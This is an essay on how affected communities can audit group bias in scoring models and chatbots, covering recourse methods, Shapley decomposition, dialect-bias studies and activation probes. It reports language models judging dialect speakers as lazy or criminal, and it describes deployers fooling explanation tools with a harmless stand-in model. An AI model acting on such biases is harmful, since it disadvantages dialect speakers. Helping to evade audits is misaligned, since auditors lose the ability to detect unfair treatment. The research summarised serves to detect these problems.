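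### Taking part in a decision already made

*Participation Is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (Sloane, Moss and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes participation as work, as consultation and as justice. *Participation in the age of foundation models* (2024) gives examples of each. A company that trains a model on users' data without consent or payment is using their participation as work. A single focus group about users' preferences is consultation. Participation as justice requires a lasting relationship in which a community helps decide whether to build the model at all. Sloane and colleagues warn of "participation-washing", in which an organisation presents the weaker forms as though they gave people power.

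Suppose the welfare office buys its model first and then holds three public meetings. Residents ask it to drop the rule about recent movers, but the office agrees only to reword the letter. When they protest later, the office can reply that it consulted them. They are worse off than if it had held no meetings, because they can no longer complain that nobody asked them. Birhane and colleagues quote Arnstein's argument that participation without a redistribution of power lets powerholders "claim that all sides were considered".

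The charge doesn't apply to every limited consultation. A meeting about the wording of a letter can produce a clearer letter, and it misleads nobody if the office admits that the model isn't open to discussion. The 2023 survey also doesn't show that researchers acted in bad faith. Most were trying to make a system easier to use, and asking users about the interface is a sensible way to do that.

### What would make participation count

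Pay is the least controversial remedy. In a 2020 preprint, Sloane and colleagues call for organisations to recognise design participation as work. One researcher told Kim and colleagues in an interview that participants, the organisation and its staff all need payment, including for time spent coordinating. Pay makes it easier for poorer people to attend, but a group that depends on the deployer for money may hesitate to criticise it. An independent fund would reduce that risk.

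Critics also want communities to join before anyone has defined the problem, and to stay involved. *Co-Producing AI* (2025) finds that developers often consult people in a single phase while experts keep control of the problem definition, the deployment and what happens afterwards. Joining early suits a union or a neighbourhood but cannot work for an algorithmic group, which does not exist until the model has sorted people. Its members need a way to take part after deployment. At that stage, people could use the measures that *The urban right to AI* proposes: rights to audit a system, ways to contest it, and triggers that would pause it.

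The most demanding condition is a right to refuse. In 2018 Māori speakers in New Zealand recorded and annotated 300 hours of their language in 10 days, enough to build tools such as speech recognition. They then refused to share the recordings with companies and insisted that Māori people build, and benefit directly from, any technology based on the recordings. Birhane and colleagues regard such refusal as a form of participation.

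Refusal worked there because the community held something the companies needed. Benefit claimants cannot withhold their data without losing their income, so they would need a legal power to stop the system. It is harder to say how far that power should extend. Birhane and colleagues argue that participatory exercises cannot replace democratic politics, especially where the state enforces the law by coercion. A permanent veto for district A over a fraud programme the whole city voted for would be hard to defend. The residents have a much better claim to a pause while someone investigates why the model flags so many innocent people among them.

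### When a breakdown exposes one person

Whoever represents a group also has to decide how finely to break down the group's figures. In the invented fraud case, the tenants' union might ask for district A's figures by type of household.

| Household | Claimants | Flagged | Committed fraud | Innocent claimants flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single adults without children | 290 | 78 | 6 | 72 of 284 (25.4%) |
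| Couples | 150 | 40 | 3 | 37 of 147 (25.2%) |
| Lone mothers | 59 | 31 | 0 | 31 of 59 (52.5%) |
| Lone fathers | 1 | 1 | 1 | none |
| Total | 500 | 150 | 10 | 140 of 490 (28.6%) |

The table shows that the model flags innocent lone mothers about twice as often as other innocent claimants, a difference that the district total hid. Although the table doesn't name the district's one lone father on benefits, anyone who knows him can learn from it that he committed fraud.

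Deleting his row would not protect him, because a reader can subtract the other rows from the total. The office would have to hide a second row. If it hid the lone mothers, readers could still work out that the two missing rows contain 60 claimants, 32 of them flagged and one guilty, but not which figures belong to the women. Merging the two rows into "lone parents" has the same effect. It hides that nearly all of these people are women, and Wachter lists single parents among the groups the law does not protect. It also puts 59 mothers under suspicion of a fraud that none of them committed.

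Merging the father with the 290 single adults would be better. The table would no longer single him out, and it would still show the finding about lone mothers. But nobody could then see how the model treated lone fathers. One father can't show a pattern, but if there were six and the model had flagged them all, the merged row would hide that. Software that searches through many combinations of characteristics would produce far more of these small cells.

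A minimum cell size does not fully protect people either. If the district had three lone fathers and all three had committed fraud, the table would expose them all. The office could instead show the full table to an independent auditor, who would publish only the finding about lone mothers, but the residents would have to trust the auditor. The union's members may prefer to see everything, but they should not decide by majority vote, because the lone father bears nearly all the risk and has at most one vote.

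## Which methods show how a model treats a group?

A table of flag rates, like the one for district A, shows that a model treats groups differently, but not what would have to change for the flagged people to be cleared or which inputs produce the difference. Computer scientists have extended counterfactual explanations from single people to groups to address the first problem, and have extended feature attribution to address the second. These methods apply to models that score people from tabular data, with a row for each person and a column for each fact about them. Language models, which process free text, need other methods.

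The counterfactual methods study recourse, a change that a person can make, or that someone can make for them, to turn an unfavourable decision into a favourable one. If a bank's model approves men and women at the same rate, comparing approval rates would not show whether the refused women are much further from approval than the refused men.

### Early summaries of recourse

*Beyond Individualized Recourse* (Rawal and Lakkaraju, 2020) introduces AReS, a method meant to let decision-makers check a model's recourse before deploying it. AReS summarises recourse for a population in two-level rules. The outer rule picks out a subgroup, and the inner rule gives what refused people in that subgroup would have to change. In one summary of a credit model, unmarried women without a house would have had to marry and own a house, while some men needed only to clear their critical loans.

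AReS searches for a short list of rules that work when people follow them, apply to many of the people refused, and ask for as little as possible. To measure how much a rule asks, Rawal and Lakkaraju propose showing people two features at a time and asking which is harder to change. A standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model, turns the answers into costs:

p_ij = e^(β_i) / (e^(β_i) + e^(β_j))

Here p_ij is the share of answers in which feature i is harder to change than feature j, and β_i and β_j are the costs of the two features. If three-quarters of people say that income is harder to change than the number of bank accounts, the cost of income is about 1.1 higher. In their experiments, Rawal and Lakkaraju generated the answers at random instead of asking people.

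The AReS paper tested its summaries on readers, using a bail model built to be biased. Defendants who were not white had to change twice as many features as white defendants to get a different decision. The 21 participants saw either AReS's rules or averages of individual counterfactuals. Of those who saw the rules, 90% noticed a bias and 70% described it correctly. Of the ten who saw the averages, two noticed a bias and none described it correctly. The averages themselves were misleading. In a follow-up with 36 more people, the rules again did much better when the model was a neural network. With logistic regression, a simpler model, both groups noticed the bias equally often.

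AReS gives everyone covered by a rule the same change, which forces a compromise. "Earn £5,000 more" helps only people who are already close to approval, while "earn £20,000 more" helps nearly everyone but asks too much of most of them. Ley, Mishra and Magazzeni (2023), in *GLOBE-CE*, keep the direction of the change the same for the whole group and let its size vary:

x′ = x + kδ

The direction δ might be "raise your income", and k is the smallest amount that changes the result for person x.

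A poor search can make a model seem biased when it isn't. If the software finds the easiest route to approval for men but misses the easiest one for women, women will seem worse off even when the model puts both equally far from approval. The same mistake can hide a real bias. Ley and colleagues tested this with 24 people who had a background in machine learning, and analysed 16 of their responses, eight for AReS and eight for GLOBE-CE. One of their models had rules that demanded more of women. Yet most of the women it rejected needed only one change, with a difficulty score of 1, while most of the rejected men needed changes with a score of 2. Seven of the eight people using AReS reported a bias in recourse, but none described it correctly. Seven of the eight using GLOBE-CE described it correctly, helped by a chart that showed how many people each rule applied to.

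### FACTS: one action each, or one action for all

Kavouras, Giannopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness Aware Counterfactuals for Subgroups*, introduced FACTS, which compares how easily two groups can obtain recourse. An action, written a, is a set of changes to a person's features, such as moving to a managerial job and working overtime. If a person x makes those changes, the model sees a(x) instead, and h(a(x)) = 1 means that its decision is now favourable. The effectiveness of an action is the share of a refused group G for whom it works:

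eff(a, G) = |{x in G : h(a(x)) = 1}| / |G|

Usually several actions are possible, and FACTS offers two ways of combining them. In the micro view, each person picks whichever action suits her. Micro-effectiveness is the share of the group for whom at least one action in the set A works:

aeff_μ(A, G) = |{x in G : h(a(x)) = 1 for some a in A}| / |G|

In the macro view, one action applies to everybody. Macro-effectiveness is the share for whom the best single action works:

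aeff_M(A, G) = max over a in A of |{x in G : h(a(x)) = 1}| / |G|

Suppose a bank refuses ten people. Higher savings would get four of them approved, lower debts would get three others approved, and neither would help the remaining three. Micro-effectiveness is 70%, because seven people could get approved through one of the two changes. Macro-effectiveness is 40%, because the best single change would get four people approved.

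Actions also have costs. A person's recourse cost is the lowest cost of any action that works for her, or a preset maximum if none does. Earlier researchers mostly compared groups by mean recourse cost, which Kavouras and colleagues show can mislead. In their example, a company's model for picking promotion candidates turns down ten employees, five from each of two racial groups.

| | Group 0 | Group 1 |
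|---|---|---|
| Mean cost of recourse | 2 | 2.2 |
| Share who can obtain recourse at a cost of 2 or less | 60% | 80% |

The mean suggests a bias against group 1, but one employee in that group faces a cost of 6 and the other four average 1.25. If nobody can manage a cost above 2, perhaps because the next promotion round is too close, four of the five employees in group 1 can win promotion, compared with three of the five in group 0. By this measure, the bias is against group 0.

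Both figures are correct. The mean measures the total effort required of each group, and the share measures how many people can make the required changes in time. FACTS can therefore plot the share who obtain recourse at every level of effort, so that an auditor sees both. With five people in each group, a single employee accounts for 20 percentage points, so a real audit would need many more people.

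### Why one action for all suits a community

The macro view shows what a policy change would achieve. In another part of the promotion example, the two racial groups need the same effort to get promoted when each employee takes the easiest route, so the micro view shows no bias. But employees in one group need to win more valuable contracts, while employees in the other need to work more efficiently. A single training programme would get two-thirds of one group promoted and nobody in the other. A company choosing a programme, or a union bargaining over one, would want to know this.

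Residents are in a similar position when they ask a council or a welfare office for a measure that covers all of them. The institution then has to make the change, which partly answers Pamuk's objection that counterfactuals make families responsible for a system's demands. In the invented fraud case, suppose 100 of the 150 flagged claimants in district A had moved because of the demolition. If the office agreed to record council-ordered moves as no move, it would clear 67% of the flagged people in A and nobody in B.

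The same calculation exposes a weakness in FACTS. By the standard of equal effectiveness, the measure looks unfair to district B because it helps none of B's flagged claimants. FACTS compares only people who have already received an unfavourable decision and ignores how many there are, so the comparison does not show that the model flags innocent people 3.5 times as often in A as in B. An analyst also needs the flag rates to see this. In addition, a FACTS action changes only the facts about people, not the model's rule. If the residents want the office to stop counting moves, someone has to rerun the model without that input.

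### What FACTS found in census data

Kavouras and colleagues tested FACTS on Adult, a set of US census records that researchers often use to compare methods. They trained a model to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year and treated a prediction of lower earnings as the unfavourable decision, although nobody was refused anything. FACTS listed combinations of features shared by at least 1% of the men and 1% of the women with unfavourable predictions. It took its actions from combinations that were common among people with favourable predictions. It then ranked the subgroups by how differently men and women fared, using several definitions of fairness.

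| Definition | Men and women in a subgroup fare equally if |
|---|---|
| Equal effectiveness | The same share of each can obtain recourse |
| Equal choice for recourse | The same number of actions work for at least a set share of each |
| Equal effectiveness within budget | The same share of each can obtain recourse at or below a set cost |
| Equal cost of effectiveness | Helping a set share of each costs the same |
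| Fair effectiveness-cost trade-off | The same share of each can obtain recourse at every cost |
| Equal mean recourse | Recourse costs each the same on average |

The results depended heavily on the definition. One subgroup consisted of white, married clerks who worked full-time in the private sector. It ranked first when FACTS counted the actions that worked for at least 70% of people, because men had six more such actions than women. Under equal effectiveness it ranked 10,063rd, because the shares of men and women who could obtain recourse differed by only 0.04 percentage points.

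Another subgroup was sales workers aged 41 to 50. Moving into management changed the prediction for about 40% of the men, and under equal effectiveness the women were 32 percentage points behind. Under equal cost of effectiveness, FACTS ranked this subgroup as the most unfair when the target was to help 30% of people, because no action worked for 30% of the women. When the target was 70%, it gave the subgroup a perfect fairness score only because no action worked for 70% of either sex.

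FACTS also reported a bias against men among white people in their forties who lived outside a family and had never married. Getting married was the action that worked for 70% of the women in that subgroup. This is useful evidence that the model treats marriage as a sign of high earnings, but no person or policymaker could sensibly follow it as advice.

### Ruling out impossible changes

Fragkathoulas, Papanikou and colleagues (2025), in *FACEGroup*, try to exclude unrealistic actions from the start. They build a network of the people in the data and link one person to another only if the change between them is small and possible. For example, no link can change someone's race or make them younger. A refused person has recourse if a chain of links leads from them to someone the model approves. The method then looks for a few approved people who can serve as targets for the whole group. It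 can either help as many people as possible while limiting how much each must change, or help a required share of them while keeping the largest change as small as possible.

No link connects people who differ in certain attributes, such as race, so the network splits into separate clusters of people who can reach the same targets. In the Adult data, nine targets covered all the women, with a maximum cost of 0.93, and 12 covered all the men, with a maximum of 1.04. Among both women and men, the cluster of Black people needed the most targets and had the highest maximum cost. But these were also the largest clusters, and larger clusters tend to need more targets regardless of how the model treats their members.

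The audit excluded people with no feasible route to approval, although they are the worst off. Auditors using FACEGroup should therefore report how many people they excluded from each group, and why.

Fragkathoulas and colleagues also checked the older methods against their network. On Adult, only 0.24% of GLOBE-CE's 421 suggested targets were feasible under all the constraints, compared with 15.68% of AReS's. FACEGroup necessarily scored 100% on every dataset, because it picks its targets from the same network used for the test. The other methods' low scores suggest that an auditor who relied on those methods could conclude that a group had recourse when most of the suggested changes were impossible.

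A feasible change can still be useless as advice. In most of the clusters, the changes that led to a favourable prediction often included growing older. The network allows this because people do age, but a refused applicant can only wait for it to happen.

### Can the advice itself be made fair?

Auditors use these methods to look for unfair recourse, while other researchers try to generate counterfactuals that are fair to begin with. *Explain it in the Same Way!* (Artelt and Hammer, 2022) adjusts the advice so that it requires about the same effort from two groups on average, without changing the model. For one credit model, the median effort was 0.23 for one sex and 0.25 for the other before the adjustment, and 0.43 for both afterwards. The method equalized the groups by making the typical advice harder for both. The easier routes still existed because the model had not changed, so a bank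 that did this would be withholding useful information from applicants to improve a fairness statistic.

*Fair Recourse for All* (Ezzeddine, Ammar and colleagues, 2026) describes a more promising approach. A learning program proposes up to five actions for everyone and earns rewards when more people obtain recourse, when the two protected groups succeed at similar rates, and when the changes are small. Different versions of the reward favour individual choice, a single action for all, or an equal number of options for each group, and a hybrid combines individual choice with equal options. The table shows the share of each protected group that obtained recourse.

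| Dataset | Individual choice | One action for all | Equal number of options | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (race) | 100% and 100% | 100% and 100% | 97.5% and 98.5% | 99% and 100% |
| Arrest records (gender) | 98% and 94% | 98% and 94% | 98% and 92% | 98% and 92% |
| Alzheimer's (gender) | 87% and 83% | 76% and 79% | 61.6% and 61.1% | 85% and 86% |

The hybrid version kept success rates high while giving both groups the same number of options. But the success rates depend on what the program may change. In the Alzheimer's data, it could alter patients' scores on tests of memory and daily functioning, and in the arrest data it could alter a person's age at their latest arrest. People can't simply decide to score better on these tests, and they can't change how old they were when they were arrested. The high success rates show that the program can find changes that would produce the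 desired prediction, which is easier than finding changes that people can make.

Ezzeddine and colleagues first trained each model to reduce differences in its decisions between the groups, and only then generated the advice. Anyone offering fair recourse should do the same, because balanced advice could otherwise make a discriminatory model look fair, which is known as fairwashing.

### Dividing a gap among the model's inputs

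Feature attribution can show which inputs produce a gap between two groups. The usual tool is the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing an outcome among contributors. SHAP, described earlier, uses it to divide one person's score. To divide a gap, an analyst calculates how large the gap would be if the model used only some of its inputs, with the others averaged out. She adds the inputs one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much each one changes the gap.

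Suppose a second welfare office uses a model with two inputs, recent moves and irregular earnings. The model flags 30% of claimants in one district and 10% in another, a gap of 20 percentage points.

| What the model knows | Gap between the districts |
|---|---|
| Neither input | 0 points |
| Recent moves only | 10 points |
| Irregular earnings only | 4 points |
| Both inputs | 20 points |

If the analyst adds recent moves first, they contribute 10 points. If she adds them second, they raise the gap from 4 to 20 points and so contribute 16, for an average of 13. Irregular earnings contribute 4 points when added first and 10 when added second, for an average of 7. The two averages, 13 and 7, add up to the full gap of 20.

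The analyst can reach the same result by averaging individual attributions within each group and subtracting one group's averages from the other's. The overall average score, from which SHAP measures everyone, cancels out:

E(f | A) − E(f | B) = Σ_i [E(Φ_i | A) − E(Φ_i | B)]

The left side is the gap between the average scores of groups A and B, and each term on the right is one input's share of that gap. *Explainability for fair machine learning* (2020) derives Shapley values of this kind for the difference between two groups' average outcomes, and also gives a version that compares only people who are alike in chosen respects. An analyst could use that version to compare claimants with the same type of household, so that a difference in household types is not mistaken for a difference in treatment.

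Dividing the gap between groups is worthwhile even when their totals are equal. *Shapley meets Rawls* (2026), which adapts a method economists use to break down income inequality, points out that differences between groups can cancel out. If recent moves raised one district's flag rate by 8 points relative to another's and irregular earnings lowered it by 8, the two districts would have the same total rate. The equal totals would hide the fact that people in the first district who had moved but had regular earnings still faced more investigations.

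Comparing averages can miss a difference between groups. A 2020 workshop paper by Lundberg proposed comparing the groups' mean attributions, but *Beyond Demographic Parity* (2023) argues for comparing whole distributions instead. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) uses an example to show why checking the inputs one by one is still not enough. A model subtracts one coin toss from another, counting heads as 1 and tails as 0. One group contains everyone whose two tosses match, and the other contains everyone whose tosses differ. Each toss, taken alone, has the same distribution in both groups, so its attributions do too. But everyone in the matching group scores 0, while half of the other group scores 1 and half scores −1. If only a score of 1 wins a benefit, nobody in the matching group gets it, while half of the other group does.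 To find the difference, the analyst has to look at combinations of attributions.

Even a correct division of the gap covers only the model's inputs. In the original fraud case, it would attribute the whole gap between districts A and B to recent moves and leave out the demolition.

### Results that depend on the analyst's choices

The choice of which groups to compare matters because an average over a large group can hide a difference within it. In the Alzheimer's data, under the version of fair recourse that gave both sexes an equal number of options, their success rates were within half a percentage point of each other. When Ezzeddine and colleagues split the patients into three clusters and generated new actions for each, the difference between the sexes in one cluster was 11.1 points.

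Setting costs involves just as much judgement. Kavouras and colleagues assigned a weight to each feature in the Adult data by hand. Changing age received 10, marital status 5, occupation 4 and working hours 2. Changing native country also received 4, which makes it as easy as changing occupation and easier than changing marital status. They call the weights merely indicative, and FACTS lets users supply their own, but changing the weights can change which group seems worse off. That is one reason for definitions that don't use costs, such as equal choice for recourse. Those definitions still need a threshold, and Kavouras and colleagues acknowledge that the ones in the published results, 30% and 70%, were arbitrary.

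The best remedy is to publish the choices made in the analysis and repeat it with different ones. Rawal and Lakkaraju recommend running AReS several times with different settings and listing each rule's accuracy beside it. They warn that their method can hide real biases, particularly against groups with few people in the data, and can show biases that do not exist. They treat its findings as a reason to investigate further, not as proof of discrimination.

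False findings become more likely as the number of groups grows. FACTS ranked more than 10,000 subgroups of the Adult data. If an analyst tested 10,000 groups at the usual 5% significance level and the model treated them all fairly, about 500 would by chance appear to be treated unfairly. Results vary most for small groups, so these groups tend to rank highest when groups are sorted by size of disparity. The sales workers, for instance, made up between 1% and 2% of the people with unfavourable predictions.

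Statisticians have standard ways to handle this problem. The analyst can demand stronger evidence when she tests more groups, or check the most striking findings on data that the search did not use. She can also pull the estimates for small groups towards the overall average, as one of the newer measures for overlapping groups does. If the residents of district A ask about their own district before anyone has seen the results, the analyst is testing one suspicion instead of 10,000. An automated search can still find people who don't know that they have anything in common, but the analyst needs to test the finding again before anyone tells them that the model is biased against them.

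### Explanations that hide bias

All the methods so far assume that the deployer gives the auditor honest access to the model. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026) reviews research on what happens when the deployer doesn't. Most explanation software sends a model many test cases and analyzes the answers. A dishonest deployer could use a harmless model to answer the test cases and a biased one to decide about real people. In published experiments on predicting income and reoffending, this trick worked against SHAP and another popular attribution method. A deployer could also present a simpler model that agrees with the real one in most cases but appears to use fairer reasons. Other researchers made race look less important in an explanation while the model still relied on it.

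Attributions can be misleading even when nobody is being dishonest. When postcode is closely related to race, the way SHAP divides credit between them may reflect how often they occur together rather than which one drives the result. The postcode then looks like a neutral reason for a racial difference in results.

Popoola and Sheppard conclude that no method which only studies a model's answers can certify that the model's reasoning is fair. This is a stronger claim than that of the earlier research they cite, which mostly constructed particular cases where such methods fail. They argue that different underlying causes can produce the same answers, so an auditor cannot tell from the answers alone which causes are at work. Even if these methods fail only in some cases, a worrying result deserves more trust than a reassuring one, because few deployers would rig a system to look more biased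 than it is.

Popoola and Sheppard recommend models that are simple enough to read, or audits that examine the model directly. An auditor could also check the model against records of real decisions, by running past claimants' files through it and comparing the answers with the decisions those people received. If the two disagree, the deployer used a different model from the one it tested. Manipulating an explanation also does not change how many innocent people the office has investigated in each district.

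### Unequal explanations

An explanation given in good faith can still be less accurate for some groups than for others. Many methods approximate a complicated model with a simple one for cases similar to each person's. If a minority has few people in the data, there are few similar cases and the approximation is often worse. If people's circumstances are changing quickly, advice that was correct when they received it may also no longer work by the time they have followed it.

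Researchers can measure the difference. One formula in Popoola and Sheppard's survey first scores the quality of each explanation, for instance by how faithfully it reflects the model, and then compares the share of each group whose explanations reach a minimum standard:

ΔREF = |share of group 1 above the standard − share of group 0 above the standard|

If 90% of the majority and 70% of a minority receive explanations that meet the standard, ΔREF is 0.2. An organisation that publishes explanations could report this figure alongside them. Reducing the gap may require better data or a different model, since changing the explanation software does not add examples to the parts of the dataset that have few.

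Explanations can be equally accurate for two groups but more useful to one of them. The advice "Increase your income by $15,000" may be correct for two refused applicants but much harder to follow for the one who faces discrimination at work. An explanation that a data scientist reads in half a minute may take someone else much longer, or they may need a lawyer to understand it. Popoola and Sheppard say that no existing measure shows whether different groups can understand and act on the explanations they receive, and they call for tests with people.

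### Have affected people used these methods?

Few people have used these methods in published experiments. In the studies of AReS and GLOBE-CE, participants looked for biases in models built for the purpose, and the GLOBE-CE participants all had a background in AI. The papers on FACTS, FACEGroup and fair recourse evaluate the methods on benchmark datasets. These experiments show that software can find differences between groups and that some readers can recognise them. They provide no evidence that a tenants' union could use the output to win a change from a welfare office.

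Affected people could contribute well before they see any results. Claimants know better than a programmer whether it is harder to change jobs, find childcare or move house, and they could answer the paired questions that Rawal and Lakkaraju answered at random. They could also rule out actions that no one in their position could take, and name the groups they want the auditor to compare. If claimants and officials disagreed about the costs, the auditor could run the analysis with both sets of costs and report whether the finding holds for both.

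## Can language models be explained to the groups they treat differently?

Suppose the welfare office also runs a chatbot that answers claimants' questions, and residents of district A suspect that it gives them worse advice than other people get. The chatbot runs on a language model, a program that takes in text and produces more text. The methods for explaining scoring models would not help the residents much, because a language model has no column for district or income that an analyst could change or assign credit to. But a claimant's spelling, grammar or mention of the bus she takes may still reveal a good deal about her. The model can respond to any of these signs, including ones that nobody has thought to check.

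The effects are also harder to count. A fraud model either flags a claimant or doesn't, whereas a chatbot gives thousands of people answers in different words. A claimant who never hears about hardship payments cannot know that the chatbot told someone else about them. She also can't rely on the chatbot to explain its answer. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, point out that language models do not reliably describe how they arrived at an answer and often give convincing but spurious reasons.

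A full explanation would have to show that the answers differ between groups, that the model represents something about the group internally, and that this representation causes the difference. Evidence for one of these claims is easy to mistake for evidence for another.

### Changing nothing but the group marker

The residents could write 200 questions about stopped benefits in their own dialect and translate each one into standard English. Suppose the chatbot mentions the right to appeal in 160 answers to the standard versions but in only 130 answers to the dialect versions. In 35 pairs it mentions the right only when answering the standard version, and in five pairs only when answering the dialect version. The two versions of each question have the same meaning, and chance would rarely produce such an uneven split, so the wording is very probably causing the difference.

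Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, ran a test of this kind on African American English. They took 2,019 tweets in the dialect and a translation of each into standardized American English, so that "they be feelin too real" became "they feel too real". They put each text into a prompt such as "A person who says … tends to be" and measured how likely the model was to continue with a given word:

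p(x | v(t); θ)

Here t is the tweet, v(t) is the prompt containing it, x is a word such as "lazy" or "intelligent", and θ is the model. If "lazy" is more likely after the dialect tweets than after their translations, the model associates laziness with the dialect, even though no prompt mentions race. Hofmann and colleagues repeated the test with unpaired tweets. This is more realistic, because dialect and topic tend to go together, but a difference may then come from the topic. The two versions gave similar results overall.

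They tested 12 versions of five language models, the newest of which was GPT-4. When the prompts named African Americans, GPT-4's five strongest associations were "passionate", "intelligent", "ambitious", "artistic" and "brilliant". When the prompts used African American English without naming African Americans, they were "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". The models also matched speakers of the dialect with less prestigious jobs. In invented trials where the only evidence was a statement by the defendant, the models convicted 68.7% of the time if the statement was in African American English and 62.1% if it was in standard English. For defendants who had committed first-degree murder, they chose the death penalty over life imprisonment 27.7% of the time for the dialect and 22.8% for standard English.

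The usual remedies did not reduce prejudice against the dialect. Larger models showed less prejudice when prompts explicitly mentioned African Americans, but more when prompts only used their dialect. Training on human feedback improved GPT-3.5's associations with African Americans when they were named, but had no clear effect on its associations with their dialect.

Hofmann and colleagues also came close to a feature attribution for language. They tested several features of the dialect separately, such as "ain't" and the "be" that marks a habit, and each one evoked the stereotypes. A community could learn from this which turns of phrase trigger worse treatment. But the findings would be a poor basis for advice, because telling people to stop writing "ain't" is the sort of counterfactual that Pamuk objects to: it leaves the model unchanged and makes its users adapt.

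### Do newer models do the same?

Developers have since replaced all of those models, but newer models still show dialect bias. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026) tested ten models for the adjectives they associate with speakers of African American English. Nine showed raised negative associations when the speaker was a prospective neighbour, and all ten did when the speaker was a prospective roommate. The models came from Western, East Asian, Middle Eastern and European developers, so an organisation cannot avoid the problem by buying from another part of the world.

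The shared pattern suggests a shared source in web text, although comparing outputs cannot trace the bias to particular data. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) lists some more likely sources. African American English makes up between 0.007% and 0.18% of the documents in major training datasets, partly because filters remove it. Reward models, which developers use to score answers during training, are also about 4% less accurate on average with texts in the dialect.

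*Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025) also found significant bias in nearly all models on nearly all traits. On a scale where 0 means no bias, GPT-5 Mini scored 1.0 for associating text in dialect with the word "uneducated", and 0.98 when the prompt only named the dialect. Where naming and using a dialect had different effects, naming it usually produced the stronger bias. Hofmann and colleagues had found the opposite for race. A plausible reason is that developers have trained their models to speak well of racial groups but have given little thought to speakers of German dialects. Communities should therefore test models both by naming their group and by writing in its dialect.

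The amount of bias a test finds also depends on its set-up. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) had models rate equivalent tweets either separately or next to each other, and found more bias in the direct comparison. An audit that scores job applications one at a time could therefore understate the bias of a tool that ranks applicants against one another. Audits can also look for problems other than bad ratings. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) audits models for changing a user's dialect without saying so.

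Matched prompts can show that a group marker changes the output, but not how it does so. The residents would need to know how if they wanted the office to fix the cause and not just the answers to the 200 questions they happened to ask.

### Reading a model's estimate of its user

As a language model processes a message, each successive layer of calculation produces long lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a small program that tries to guess a fact about the user from these numbers. Chen and colleagues built probes for LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open model, which means that anyone can download it and inspect its activations. In simplified notation, each probe calculates

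p = σ(w · x)

where x is a list of 5,120 activations and w is a list of weights. The probe multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results. The function σ then turns the total into a probability, for instance that the user is a woman.

Chen and colleagues lacked real conversations labelled with the users' characteristics, so they had language models play users of different ages, genders, education levels and social classes in about 13,900 conversations. On conversations held back from training, the best probes identified the characteristic 94% to 98% of the time.

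A high score shows that the activations contain the information, but the model might never use it. Chen and colleagues therefore shifted the activations while the model was writing its answer, without changing the conversation. They shifted them in the direction associated with, for example, a richer or poorer user. They tried 30 questions for each characteristic, and in 93% to 100% of cases GPT-4 could tell from a pair of answers which way the activations had been shifted. When asked about travel to Hawaii, the chatbot had suggested both direct and connecting flights. After they shifted the activations toward low socioeconomic status, it said that no direct flights were available.

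They then built a dashboard beside the chat window that shows the model's current estimate of the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, and lets the user change it. Nineteen people tried the dashboard while asking for help with an outfit, a trip and an exercise plan. After six turns, the estimates of age, gender and education were right 78% of the time on average. Over all turns, these estimates were right more often for men (70.4%) than for women (58.6%).

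Nearly half the participants discovered biased answers, many by experimenting with the settings. When one set his socioeconomic status to low, the model cut a ten-day trip to the Maldives to eight days. A woman who got better answers after setting her gender to male said it made her sad that "the settings to get a better answer didn't actually match my profile". Estimates that were wrong about the user could still correctly show what the model was acting on. The dashboard showed one man as female, and the model was recommending dresses to him.

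Participants strongly wanted to see the estimates (6.11 on a 7-point scale), though five found them uncomfortable. One said that a poor person might not enjoy having to tell a chatbot that she is poor.

The dashboard shows each person only one conversation, so a community would have to collect readings and answers from many members to learn how the model treats them as a group. It also covers only characteristics for which someone has built a probe. Chen and colleagues dropped "non-binary" as a category because, among other problems, it was confused with sexual orientation in their generated data. Speakers of a dialect would have no setting to change until someone trained a probe for that dialect, preferably on their own writing rather than a language model's imitation of it.

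### When a model represents a group but treats it equally

In the residents' test, an analyst might find that the chatbot's internal estimate of the user's education is lower for the dialect versions. To find out whether this estimate makes the chatbot give people less information about appeals, she would set it to the same level for both versions and send the 200 pairs again. If the gap shrank from 15 percentage points to three, the estimate would account for most of it, but if the gap didn't change, she would have to look for another cause.

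A model can represent a group without treating it differently. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) gave open models 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that were identical except for a name associated with Black or white Americans. Google's Gemma 3 approved 27.13% of the applications with Black names and 27.27% of those with white names. The decisions differed in only 22 pairs, 12 of which favoured the white name, so an audit of the decisions would have found no bias.

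Inside the model, however, the activations for the two sets of applications grew further apart from layer to layer until just before the end. Tripathy and Buckmann took 32 approved applications with white names and pushed their activations towards the average for Black names. In some of the middle layers, a strong enough push turned almost all the approvals into refusals. Pushing refused applications with Black names in the other direction had much less effect. In another model, Qwen 2.5, the decisions that changed were mainly those on applications with Black names.

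Tripathy and Buckmann conclude that checking decisions is not enough, which is sensible advice for a bank that may later retrain its model. But the push that reversed nearly all the approvals was 40 times the average difference in activations between the two sets of names. This shows that the representation can sway a decision under extreme conditions, while the equal approval rates suggest that it does not in ordinary use. As a control, they compared names from within the same racial group, which produced smaller differences in the activations and changed fewer decisions. That is what one would expect if race mattered, but the push was also smaller because it was 40 times a smaller difference. A refused applicant could not use this evidence to claim that her name counted against her.

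### Finding patterns that nobody has named

Matched prompts and probes test only the groups and characteristics that someone chose in advance, but a sparse autoencoder can suggest patterns that nobody was looking for. It is a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of many thousands of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Ideally each feature corresponds to one recognisable idea, which researchers identify by reading the passages that activate the feature most. To compare two groups, an analyst runs many texts about each group through the model, ranks the features by how well they distinguish the groups, and reads the passages that most activate the highest-ranked features.

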